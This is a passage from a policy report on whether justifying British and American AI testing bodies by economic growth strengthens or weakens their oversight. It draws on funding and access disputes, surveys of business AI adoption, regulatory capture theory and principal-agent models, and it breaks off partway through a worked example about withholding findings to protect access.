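# Does Pro-Innovation Framing Strengthen or Weaken Government AI Oversight?

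## The dispute and four ways to judge an overseer

Since late 2023, several governments have set up small technical teams to examine the most advanced AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was the first. The United States has a counterpart inside its Commerce Department (the US centre), which has had three names in three years. Neither can order a company to do anything. Each depends on politicians for funding and on companies for access to their models. Politicians increasingly justify such bodies by what they do for economic growth, AI adoption and national advantage, and people disagree about whether this framing strengthens or weakens oversight. Supporters say it keeps the bodies funded and the developers cooperative. Critics think an overseer promoted as an aid to an industry will be slow to embarrass it.

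In November 2026 both lines of thought appeared in one parliamentary document, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee argued that AI will not spread through the British economy unless people trust it, and that Britain could earn money by exporting AI assurance, meaning testing, audit or certification that gives others justified confidence in a system. It also warned that UK AISI "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early sight of new models, or action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. It therefore wanted statutory powers. Three years earlier Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, had used much the same reasoning about trust while defending a purely voluntary scheme, in the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), so the growth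 argument alone doesn't settle how much power an overseer should have.

### What a testing body does

An AI testing body is a government unit that evaluates advanced AI models, usually without power to order anything. Camrose listed three jobs for the British one: evaluating the most capable ("frontier") models for risk, driving basic safety research, and passing information between governments and other organisations. In a typical evaluation, a developer gives the body's staff access to a model, ideally before the public can use it (pre-deployment testing). The staff set the model tasks that bear on some danger, such as hacking tasks of increasing length, and record how far it gets. They tell the developer about weaknesses, tell ministers what the model can do, and sometimes publish their findings. Narayan (2026), the current AI minister, cited one such result in *Artificial intelligence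 update*, a statement to Parliament. The length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British body with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment work.

A regulator has expertise and also legal powers, which typically let it demand information, set rules and punish firms that break them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a contrast with the American car-safety agency, whose researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and prescribe national standards. UK AISI can test AI models and share the results with the public if the developers cooperate, but it cannot prescribe standards. A bishop on the Lords committee asked Camrose, the minister, how a company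 would be punished for declining the government's safety suggestions. Camrose replied that the company might be breaking an existing rule, and that if it wasn't, its refusal would be evidence for making one.

Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, drew a comparison with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but the state lacked the capability to enforce them, and the new inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. UK AISI has nearly the opposite problem, with more than a hundred technical experts but no statute for them to enforce.

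UK AISI has no legal power to insist on testing a developer's models, so it relies on the developer's agreement, which can be withdrawn at any time. In September 2026 it became clear that a third party could get that agreement suspended, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic appears to have complied, and did not hand over its Mythos 5.1 model, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration then reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put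 the interruption at 17 days.

### Four influences that are easy to confuse

Complaints about "pro-innovation" oversight tend to run together several things with different causes, and a remedy for one might do nothing about another.

Pro-innovation framing is language that publicly justifies an oversight body by its contribution to growth, adoption or competitiveness. When ministers gave the British institute its present name in February 2025, they promised in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy. The announcement gave the institute's staff no duty to promote anything, and the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, said their work wouldn't change.

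A promotional mandate is stronger than a framing. It is a formal duty, set in law or ministerial direction, to advance the industry that the body oversees. An official with such a duty who wants to delay a product has to weigh the delay against it, and superiors or courts may hold the official to it. A framing isn't binding in this way, and a minister can drop it in the next speech. By October 2026 Narayan was calling public safety a "non-negotiable priority", a change that didn't require amending a law.

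Security framing justifies the body on grounds of national security and crime. It often appears alongside growth language, and Kyle's announcement had plenty of both, but it has its own effects. It draws the testers closer to intelligence and defence agencies, which have money and good reasons for secrecy.

An overseer may also depend on the industry for access or money, whatever its framing. Even a body founded in strongly precautionary language would have to ask the developer for the model. The wider government can depend on the industry too. Kyle's announcement included an agreement for a different government unit to work with Anthropic on uses of AI in public services, so one part of the British state was seeking the cooperation of a company whose models another part tests.

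By August 2026 the US centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. Several causes could each explain this. Officials might have held reports back because bad news about American models conflicted with the public case for the centre, which would be an effect of framing. A formal duty to help the industry could have counted against publication. The reports might have described weaknesses that attackers could use, which is a security reason and perhaps a good one. Officials might also have feared that an annoyed developer would stop sending models. Direct political control is another possible cause, since the administration was planning in October to move three senior officials of the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by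 The Information.

The explanations predict different things. If dependence is the cause, a body should be gentler about models it needs permission to see than about open-weight models, which anyone can download. If security is the reason for secrecy, the body should withhold exploitable details but often still be able to publish its overall verdict. The effect of a framing should fade when ministers change their tone, while the effect of a mandate should last until someone changes the law or the direction.

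### Survival, access, candour and consequence

Much of the dispute comes from people judging overseers on different measures, and an overseer can do well on one and badly on another. This report applies the same four measures to every case to show these trade-offs.

**Survival** is whether the body keeps its money, staff and legal existence, as measured by budget and headcount. Camrose put the British institute's funding at about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, some £400 million in all, on condition that it kept demonstrating its value. ABC News gives the US centre's allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to put the US centre into law at $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called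 that sum insufficient, proposed $100 million and then withdrew the proposal. Promised money does not count as survival until Congress appropriates it and the centre fills the posts.

**Access** covers which models the body sees, how early and on what terms. The indicator is the number of models it examines before release, preferably as a share of major releases, since seeing five out of five is better than seeing six out of twenty. Terms are harder to observe. In 2026, the US government asked companies to share previews of powerful new models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House did not release the finished framework for voluntary testing, so outsiders could not check what developers were agreeing to.

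**Candour** is whether the body publishes adverse findings that name the developer, measured by the number of such reports. Naming matters because a statement that "some models" have weak safeguards has no consequences for any particular company. A body's criticism of itself doesn't count. UK AISI deserves credit for investigating an incident in its own testing in 2026 and publishing the results, but this is weak evidence of its willingness to embarrass a developer it relies on. A count of zero is ambiguous because the testers may have found nothing bad or seen no models, so candour can only be interpreted alongside access.

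**Consequence** is whether anyone must act on the findings. The indicator is the actions that follow, such as a postponed release, a repaired safeguard or a new rule. It is somewhat broader than the definition because it includes fixes that developers make by choice. These are worth counting, but with a note that they were voluntary, since the developer could decline next time. Of the dozens of vulnerabilities found in Britain, only those that developers fixed count here.

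### The two arguments

Those who defend growth language argue that the body must be useful to both ministers, who can cut its budget, and companies, which can withdraw its access. A government that wants growth will pay for a body that helps businesses trust AI enough to use it, and will keep paying when safety is no longer a political priority. Companies will admit testers who find flaws before criminals do and whose work reassures customers; OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. Lizzie Greenhalgh, an official who gave evidence beside Camrose, said the voluntary approach let the institute start making the world safer straight away, whereas legislation would take a while. Early access also teaches officials what they would need to know to write a sensible law. A stricter body that ministers abolish, or that no developer admits, produces no findings,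 and its experts leave to work for the companies. Defenders also consider the growth language accurate, because nervous customers do hold back from using AI and safety is what Camrose called "a necessary precondition to innovation".

The opposing argument is that an overseer is most useful on the few occasions when its findings are unwelcome, and that if ministers have justified it as a way to promote growth, reporting those findings will look like failure. Without being ordered to, staff can pick a less awkward topic, soften a sentence, wait for another round of tests or send the worst result privately to the company. Each choice is defensible on its own, and outsiders never learn which reports went unwritten. Critics of the US centre's closeness to the White House already worry that officials could alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. The general danger is regulatory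 capture, in which an industry acts to steer regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. Critics cite bank supervision before 2008 as a costly precedent. The overseer's survival and access then do little to make up for the harm. A developer can tell customers and legislators that the government has tested its model, the pressure for binding rules eases, and the public becomes more confident without being better protected. That could be worse than having no overseer, because people who know that nobody is checking might at least be careful.

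### Why a renaming is a poor experiment

The renamings look like a ready-made test of these arguments. One could compare the body's record before the change with its record after and call the difference the effect of the new framing. But the effect of a framing is the gap between what happened and what would have happened at the same date without it. That second quantity is the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. A before-and-after comparison quietly puts the old record in its place, so that what it measures is:

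*after − before = effect of the framing + whatever would have changed anyway*

Suppose an oversight body sees four models before release in the year before it is renamed and nine in the year after. If developers doubled their output in that time, and the body would have kept seeing the same share, it would have seen eight under its old name. The new framing then accounts for at most one of the five extra models, and staff experience or a frightening incident might explain that one instead. In AI, the change that would have happened anyway is likely to be large, because models have improved so fast and the incidents of summer 2026 alarmed ministers so much.

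It is unclear when the pro-innovation framing began. Camrose was already tying safety to adoption in November 2023, when the British institute was about a month old and still had "safety" in its name. When the chair of the Lords committee suggested to him that the government had moved from a pro-innovation tone that spring to a safety-first one by the autumn, he conceded that the tone had changed. The emphasis shifted again when the institute was renamed in 2025. Even before the renaming, MPs were concerned that the institute had been unable to examine some of the models that developers had agreed to share at the Bletchley Park summit, as Computer Weekly reported in 2024.

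Causation can also run backwards. Politicians change their language in response to events, as when Narayan emphasized public safety in an October speech after a summer of incidents. If ministers turn to growth language when a body is already in political danger, the bodies with the most growth language will look fragile even where the language helped them.

Britain and the United States renamed their bodies within about four months of each other in 2025, so neither can serve as a control that kept its old justification while the other changed. Older industries offer better comparisons, because legislators sometimes removed an agency's promotional duty while the industry and much of the staff stayed the same. Sudden changes within a single body can at least rule out some explanations when their cause is known. UK AISI lost access in September 2026 after a request from Washington and regained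 it when Washington reversed its position. A senior American official explained the request by saying the developers were American companies, so it is hard to attribute either change to British growth language.

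## The argument that tested AI spreads faster

The economic case for testing AI rests on four claims: businesses hold back from AI because they distrust it; testing gives them good reason to trust it; they notice the results and use more AI; and the extra use raises output. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee relied on all four in *Guardrails for growth*. The evidence for them is uneven, and the large monetary figures all relate to the last claim, that more use raises output.

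### Where the £400 billion comes from

The committee said AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity over the next decade. That would be worth up to £38 billion in additional output each year and would make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The percentages come from the OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries. According to a footnote, the committee calculated the amounts in pounds from Britain's current GDP.

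The £38 billion figure is 1.3% of an economy of about £2.9 trillion. An extra 1.3% a year, compounded for ten years, makes that economy nearly 14% larger, a gain of about £400 billion. Both figures therefore use the top of the OECD range. The bottom of the range gives about £12 billion a year and £120 billion after ten years.

The range is a projection that Filippucci, Gal and colleagues made in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* by multiplying three quantities: how much AI improves performance on a task (30%, from the most precise experiments), the share of tasks that AI can speed up, and the share of firms that will use AI in their core business by 2034. Britain had no comparable figures for such use, so they estimated it from the country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. At the low end, AI spreads as slowly as electricity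 did and can do only what the language models of 2023 could do. At the high end, it spreads as fast as mobile phones did, and additional software lets it help with many more tasks.

For Britain and three similar countries, adoption in 2034 ranges from 30% in the slow case to about 60% in the fast one. Faster adoption therefore explains roughly a doubling, but the top of the productivity range is more than three times the bottom. Most of the remaining difference comes from assumed improvements in the technology, which a British testing body doesn't control.

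The multiplication does not include trust. Trust could still matter if more of it moved Britain from the electricity path towards the mobile-phone path, and the committee seems to have something like this in mind. But Filippucci and colleagues based the paths on earlier technologies and did not estimate how trust would affect them. The £400 billion is what fast adoption of improved AI might be worth, and nobody has calculated how much of it better testing would bring.

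Economists also disagree widely about the gains from adopting AI. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Monetary Fund, cites published estimates of the rise in total factor productivity over a decade, ranging from below 1% to 35%. Total factor productivity is the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Firms' experience so far is also mixed. In *AI Adoption Research*, a survey by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 75% of the firms that used AI said it had made their workforce more productive, but 77% had seen no change in revenue.

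### Why firms do not use AI

For that survey, 3,500 firms with at least five employees answered questions by telephone between February and May 2025. Only 16% used AI, and 80% neither used it nor planned to. Interviewers asked every firm what was preventing it from adopting AI or had prevented it in the past. The most common answer, given by 71%, was that the firm had not identified a use for it. Firms also cited a lack of skills or knowledge (60%), a lack of tools (48%) and unclear regulation (28%). The list of answers did not include distrust, but 22% chose the closest option, "ethical concerns".

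DSIT emphasised ethical concerns despite that figure, because 80% of the firms that chose this answer rated it a significant barrier, the highest share for any answer. But a barrier can be severe for the few firms that face it and still explain little of the total. Multiplying the share of firms that chose each answer by the share of those firms that rated it significant gives a fairer comparison. About 18% of firms had ethical concerns and considered them significant, compared with about 36% for lack of skills and 44% for having no use for AI.

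The ethical concerns were often about things a testing body doesn't examine. One small construction firm was worried about job losses, and told interviewers that it couldn't see what AI could do "without losing one of us doing it". Others worried about bias in hiring. Evidence that a model refuses to help hackers would not reassure people with these concerns.

DSIT's researchers also held 100 longer interviews, in which most businesses said that their worries about trust had not prevented or delayed their use of AI. But some firms said that press reports of hacking or unreliability had put them off, and a transport firm that tried AI cameras on its trucks found them too unreliable to install more widely. Firms that didn't use AI expressed more distrust than those that did.

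This evidence is limited because only 9% of the nearly 39,000 firms that interviewers called completed the survey. The 71% may also include firms that said they had no use for AI because they thought it was unreliable.

A newer survey supports the same conclusion. *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026), from the ONS, Britain's statistics office, found that the share of firms with ten or more employees using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. In the latest round, 41% of these firms reported no barriers to adoption. Among the rest, lack of expertise was one of the most common barriers, followed by cost. AI use nearly tripled while no British law required anyone to test a frontier model before release, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that distrust is the main barrier to adoption.

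The committee has a better case on how deeply firms use AI. Only 10% of the adopters in the ONS survey used it extensively. A manager may let a chatbot draft emails but refuse to let an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, pay invoices. Among firms that used or planned to use each technology, 32% told DSIT that they faced significant barriers with agents, compared with 18% for text generation. Trust may well be one of those barriers, though the survey question didn't cover it. The ONS finished its fieldwork on 28 June 2026, too early to show how that summer's incidents affected firms.

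Distrust is more prominent in other surveys. SME Magazine's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports that a survey of 1,320 micro and small businesses found trust to be an obstacle, alongside cost and skills. In a chart of obstacles in Britain, Bellon and colleagues list lack of trust fourth of six, after skills, the lack of a clear use, and cost. They conclude that skills and unclear regulation are the most pressing constraints.

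Unclear regulation is a different problem from untested models. An architecture practice asked DSIT's interviewers who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building design. A law could settle that question in a way a test result can't. The growth case for clearer law is therefore at least as well supported as the one for testing. Economic estimates can also count against a stronger overseer. The government commissioned Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, which estimated that a central AI regulator could cost Britain £3 billion more in AI revenue between 2023 and 2032 than changes to the existing rules for each sector.

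### Whether buyers notice a test

Several experiments support the idea that people respond to evidence of testing. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) showed people descriptions of AI systems with or without a label certifying them as trustworthy. Across three experiments, the label increased trust and the stated intention to use the system. A label that listed the principles behind it worked better than a plain one. The researchers recruited the first experiment's 128 participants, most of whom lived in Germany, through social media and direct messages.

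*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) had a better sample, 302 people chosen to match the census. Labels again increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. That helps the committee's argument, since firms have most reason to hesitate over high-stakes uses.

These results have two limits. Participants stated their intentions without having to buy or install a system, and the experimenters drew attention to labels that a busy customer might overlook. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or an AI-generated image, and labelled some of the AI images as AI-generated. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed on average, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture had come from. A label about an image's origin differs from a safety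 certificate, but the experiment suggests that we shouldn't assume people take in what a label tells them.

Participants' trust increased even though the labels were not based on any real test. The experiments show that a certificate can increase trust, but not whether that trust is justified.

The British institute's work also differs from the labels in these experiments. It examines the underlying models for security dangers, while most firms buy finished products and worry about data security and accuracy. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledges that the institute focuses on security risks from advanced AI and does not cover assurance across the whole supply chain. Singapore's assurance pilots, which pair testing firms with companies that deploy AI, address a hesitant buyer's concerns more directly. Most British buyers would not recognise the institute's methods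 anyway. In research for DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), only 35% of business leaders were familiar with red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

A defender of the institute could reply that it protects trust even if customers never hear of it. If testers find a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, they may prevent an incident that would have scared thousands of firms away from AI. This is a more plausible way for frontier testing to lead to growth.

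Press reports of hacking deterred some firms from adopting AI, which is some evidence that tested AI spreads faster. But the argument depends on someone repairing the flaws that testing finds. The benefit is also very hard to measure, because nobody can count the incidents that didn't happen.

### The market for assurance

Testing might also contribute to growth as an industry itself. DSIT estimated that 524 firms in Britain supplied AI assurance in 2024, employed about 12,600 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. Only 84 specialised in assurance, and the largest group, at 225 firms, was AI developers.

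The forecasts for 2035 differ by a factor of nearly three. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* forecasts £6.53 billion, or growth of about 18% a year, assuming the market keeps growing as it did over the previous five years, even if many of the present obstacles remain. A year later, DSIT forecast more than £18.8 billion, or about 30% a year, "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed".

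The £18.8 billion figure assumes widespread AI adoption, so it would be circular for the committee to use it as evidence that assurance produces adoption. DSIT had already described assurance as a derivative product, for which demand rises as firms use more AI. Even this larger figure is small beside the committee's £400 billion, so most of the hoped-for growth has to come from businesses using AI.

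Frontier Economics does give a reason for the state to get involved. It lists "positive externalities" among the obstacles in this market, meaning benefits that go to people who didn't pay for them. A developer that pays for a rigorous test may make customers more confident about AI in general, including its competitors' products. Since the developer can't charge for that benefit, it will tend to buy less testing than would be best for everyone, and a publicly funded tester can make up the shortfall.

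The public also cares who does the testing. DSIT's researchers held focus groups with 35 people, who said they would not trust assurance only from a developer with a profit motive. They wanted shortcuts from a body they could believe, such as a familiar brand or a certification mark. That favours a government tester, provided it stays independent in practice.

Testing quality is also a problem. DSIT admitted the quality of assurance on sale was "currently unclear", and cited a World Privacy Forum review suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could result in harm. It planned a consortium to develop a code of ethics and professional standards. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, now leads the consortium's industry advisory group, according to WiredGov's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

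### A strict tester and a lenient one

How much a test should increase trust in a model depends on how often unsafe models pass it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers submit 100 models and 80 are safe. Before any test, a buyer who knows this should be 80% confident that any given model is safe. A strict tester passes 95% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones. A lenient tester passes 99% of the safe models and 90% of the unsafe ones.

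| Out of 100 models | Strict tester | Lenient tester |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 76 | 79.2 |
| Unsafe models that pass | 4 | 18 |
| All models that pass | 80 | 97.2 |
| Share of passing models that are safe | 95% | about 81% |
| Models that fail | 20 | 2.8 |

When a model passes, the buyer's confidence that it is safe should equal the share of passing models that are safe. For the strict tester, this is 76 ÷ 80, or 95%. For the lenient tester, it is 79.2 ÷ 97.2, or about 81%. That is barely higher than the buyer's confidence before the test, though the lenient tester did almost as much work as the strict one.

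The strict tester fails 20 models, four of which are safe. The developers of those four have a legitimate complaint, and a minister who wants to promote the industry will hear it. The lenient tester wrongly fails fewer than one safe model in a hundred, so it draws few complaints.

The comparison assumes that buyers know how strict the tester is. If they don't, they may take any pass to mean a 95% chance that the model is safe. The lenient tester then increases adoption more at first, because it approves more models and buyers trust them just as much. But about 19% of the models it approves are unsafe, not the 5% that buyers expect. When the failures become known, buyers will trust all of its passes less, including those of the safe models. A government that wants more adoption before the next election could still find the lenient tester attractive.

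Buyers can tell the two testers apart most directly by their published failures, because a tester with none to show might be lenient. Buyers also need to know which models passed. If the strict tester announced only that 20 of the 100 models had failed, a buyer would still be 80% confident in any particular model, rather than 95% confident in one known to have passed.

Publishing only the passes would be a poor substitute, because buyers may not treat a missing result as bad news. In Pfeuffer (2025), *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, 102 people rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with labels showing low, intermediate or high data security. They trusted a product without a label about as much as one with an intermediate rating, so a developer whose model had failed would do better with no label than with a low one. That advantage might shrink if labels became common,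 because de Almeida and colleagues found that people trusted an unlabelled system less once they had seen a labelled one.

The growth argument therefore depends on the testing body disclosing adverse findings. If it withholds them to protect adoption, buyers have less reason to trust the models it approves, and justified trust was supposed to be its contribution to growth. Private fixes don't solve this problem. If developers fixed ten of the 20 unsafe models without telling buyers, 90% of the models would be safe, but buyers would still be only 80% confident. The tester could inform buyers by naming the model and describing the flaw after the developer had fixed it, when the details would be less useful to an attacker.

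## Capture theory and agencies with two goals

A lenient tester pleases developers, who get their models approved, and ministers, who hear few complaints. The usual explanation for why a strict overseer becomes lenient is industry capture. But an overseer can also become lenient without industry pressure, because its funders reward the wrong work or because it fears losing something that only the industry can provide, and a rule against lobbying would do little about either cause.

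### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

The economic theory of capture owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and that it works mainly for the industry's benefit. The article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

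His reasoning starts from the effort it takes to follow policy. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. That was about $25 for each of some 200 million people, too little to justify the effort of learning how the quotas worked, let alone campaigning against them. The oil companies had strong reason to learn about the quotas and campaign for them. A politician who refused favours to ten large industries would face ten well-funded campaigns for a more obliging successor, and couldn't stay in office on the votes of people who only mildly opposed those favours.

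Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. States where the average rail journey was long, and railways therefore had less to fear, allowed heavier trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but to 14,000 pounds if it served only one. That rule is hard to explain as a way to protect the roads. His second test, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave much weaker results, and he presented his claim that concentrated industries can invest more in lobbying only as a conjecture. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket criticizes him for overclaiming, especially in the words "as a rule".

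Frontier AI fits the conjecture well, with a handful of developers on one side and a public with many other concerns on the other. It fits the rest of the theory less well, because Stigler's industries mostly wanted regulators to keep out competitors, and a testing body with no power to issue orders can't do that. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. A developer is more likely to want mild findings from a testing body, or none. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) call this kind of influence "corrosive capture," in which an industry weakens rules or their enforcement instead of seeking more rules, as Stigler's industries did.

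### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too easily. They ask anyone who alleges it to set out a view of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited isn't enough.

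In 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission. Olney argued that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it shows only that an interested observer predicted capture.

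The same standard of proof applies to the US centre, which had stopped publishing its safety reports by August 2026. A critic who called this capture would have to identify which reports the public needed, taking into account that some might help attackers, and show that withholding them served developers. Both seem feasible. The critic would also need emails, meeting records or testimony showing that developers had pressed for the halt. Without such evidence, the halt is grounds for an investigation but doesn't establish capture.

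*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book in New Rambler Review, calls their definition "exceptionally demanding" because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss more or less concede this. Their best candidate for capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major American airline for decades, but even there they find industry action hard to prove. They accept that their standard may miss some real cases, but they believe over-diagnosis is far more common now. They also complain that people who casually allege capture often want to abandon the agency or policy, not just reform it.

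They therefore distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the arrangement were scrapped or replaced entirely. A testing body that softened a few reports while getting dozens of vulnerabilities fixed would seem to be weakly captured at most. Critics who say that a lenient tester is worse than none, because its approval makes people less careful, are making the much bigger claim of strong capture. They need evidence that approval has this effect.

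### Officials who come to think like the industry

Before 2008, American bank regulators often sided with banks while apparently believing they were serving the public. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) tries to explain how this could happen without bribes or job offers. He argues that officials are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle.

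The evidence for the first two comes largely from experiments. Officer trainees in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the army had assigned them at random. In another experiment, players offered more money to people who had earned a "star" in a trivia quiz, although the experimenters had in effect handed out the stars at random. These were small-stakes games, very different from a decision about a bank's capital. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture determined what a regulator did.

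In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) later gave what he considered a plain example, an email by the lawyer who led the team investigating complex mortgage securities at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. Kwak reads it as an argument for leniency towards securities defendants in general, as "good people who have done one bad thing". A colleague who wanted to pursue senior executives at Goldman Sachs had warned the team not to think like the people who had created the securities. But Kwak admits he can't judge whether the commission would have won the larger case, so ordinary legal caution may explain part of the decision.

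Cultural capture is the clearest way for pro-innovation framing to have an effect without a promotional mandate. Kwak argues that an official who identifies as a steward of efficient markets will choose different policies from one who identifies as a defender of ordinary people against big companies, even if both want ordinary people to be better off. Testers who hear for years that their job is to unleash growth might come to see themselves as stewards of markets. If so, the effect could outlast the framing, because staff don't change their idea of their job whenever a minister changes tone.

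Pro-innovation language could also fail to influence an agency's staff. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who often have strong views about protecting the environment before they apply. A testing body that recruits people because they worry about AI may be fairly resistant to such language, at least until those people leave.

### When only one task is easy to see

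Even officials who share none of the industry's outlook may neglect safety if the people who fund them notice other work more. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard model of this problem. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the test didn't measure.

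Suppose a worker divides their time between two tasks and finds an hour on either equally tiring. If an extra hour on one task pays more, the worker will spend every hour on that task, so an employer who wants both done has to reward them equally. But an employer who can't measure one of the tasks can't reward work on it, and so has to offer no reward for either and pay a fixed wage.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's care. They assume the job is worthless without some care. Any bonus for punctuality draws all the contractor's effort away from care, so the best contract has no bonus. This result holds only because they also assume people will do some work without one.

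The result is less extreme when the tasks compete only partly. If the employer can measure just one of them, the best reward for it is:

*(benefit of the measured task − value of the unmeasured work it displaces) ÷ (1 + an allowance for risk)*

The allowance grows with measurement error and with the worker's dislike of an uncertain income. If the displaced work is worth more than the measured work, the best reward is negative, meaning the employer should discourage the measured task. If doing one task makes the other easier, nothing is displaced, so the second term becomes a gain and the reward should be higher. Much of the dispute about pro-innovation framing is over whether that term is a loss or a gain. Defenders of the framing think testing and promotion help each other, while critics think promotion displaces the testing that matters most.

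In an illustration with invented numbers, a testing body has ten units of staff time. Each unit of promotional work earns it 1 credit with ministers. A unit of safety work is just as valuable to the public, but ministers see only 30% of it, so it earns 0.3. The body earns 10 credits if it does only promotion and 3 if it does only safety work. Each unit of time moved from promotion to safety loses the body 0.7 credits, so a body that wants to protect its budget does no safety work.

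Ministers could change this by more than tripling the credit they give for the safety work they see (since 0.3 × 3⅓ = 1), by arranging to see more of it, or by no longer giving credit for promotion. In this simple example, effort jumps from one task to the other as soon as the weights cross. A real body would shift more gradually, because the first few tests of a new model are probably worth more than the fiftieth.

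It isn't obvious which of a testing body's tasks are visible to ministers. They see little when a developer fixes a flaw before release, and security may require everyone to keep quiet about it. Nobody can measure what a testing body adds to economic growth either. Ministers can more easily see activity, such as partnerships announced, models tested and vulnerabilities found. The model therefore also predicts a bias within safety work, towards running many tests and away from publishing unwelcome results, which is slow and contentious. Even if nobody had asked it to promote anything, such a body would be good at gaining access to models but bad at reporting candidly on them.

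Viscount Camrose's condition that the British institute keep demonstrating its value is reasonable for a minister to set, but it favours the kinds of value that are easy to demonstrate. A budget guaranteed for several years would be the nearest equivalent of a fixed wage, but it would give the government less control over the institute if it did nothing useful.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies the same reasoning to government agencies. He argues that they will neglect a hard-to-measure goal if it conflicts with an easy-to-measure one. This can happen without capture, and even when officials want exactly what the legislature wants. His main case is the US Forest Service, which had to produce timber and also protect wildlife and wild land. As timber became more valuable, the service increasingly allowed logging in areas it had previously protected. Partly in response, Congress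 passed the Wilderness Act of 1964 and reserved for itself the power to create or abolish wilderness areas.

Biber notes, however, that Congress itself pressed for higher timber sales when it set budgets, so the Forest Service may have correctly understood Congress's real priorities. Testers who go easy on developers might likewise understand what ministers want, in which case reforming the testing body would not address the cause. Biber also warns that rewards are cruder in government than in business, since legislators can hold an unpleasant hearing or cut a budget but don't pay by the task, and that the simple model's all-or-nothing result is too strong for a real agency.

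### Staying silent to protect access

A testing body whose only goal is safety could still have a reason to suppress a bad finding. If it relies on voluntary access, the developer may respond to publication by refusing to let it test later models. The testing body will publish only if the finding's value today is greater than the expected loss of later access.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a finding is worth 4. There is a 20% chance that the developer will respond by excluding the body permanently. Access is worth 3 a year, and the body values each year at 0.9 of the year before. The value of all later access is then:

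*3 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 3 × 9 = 27*

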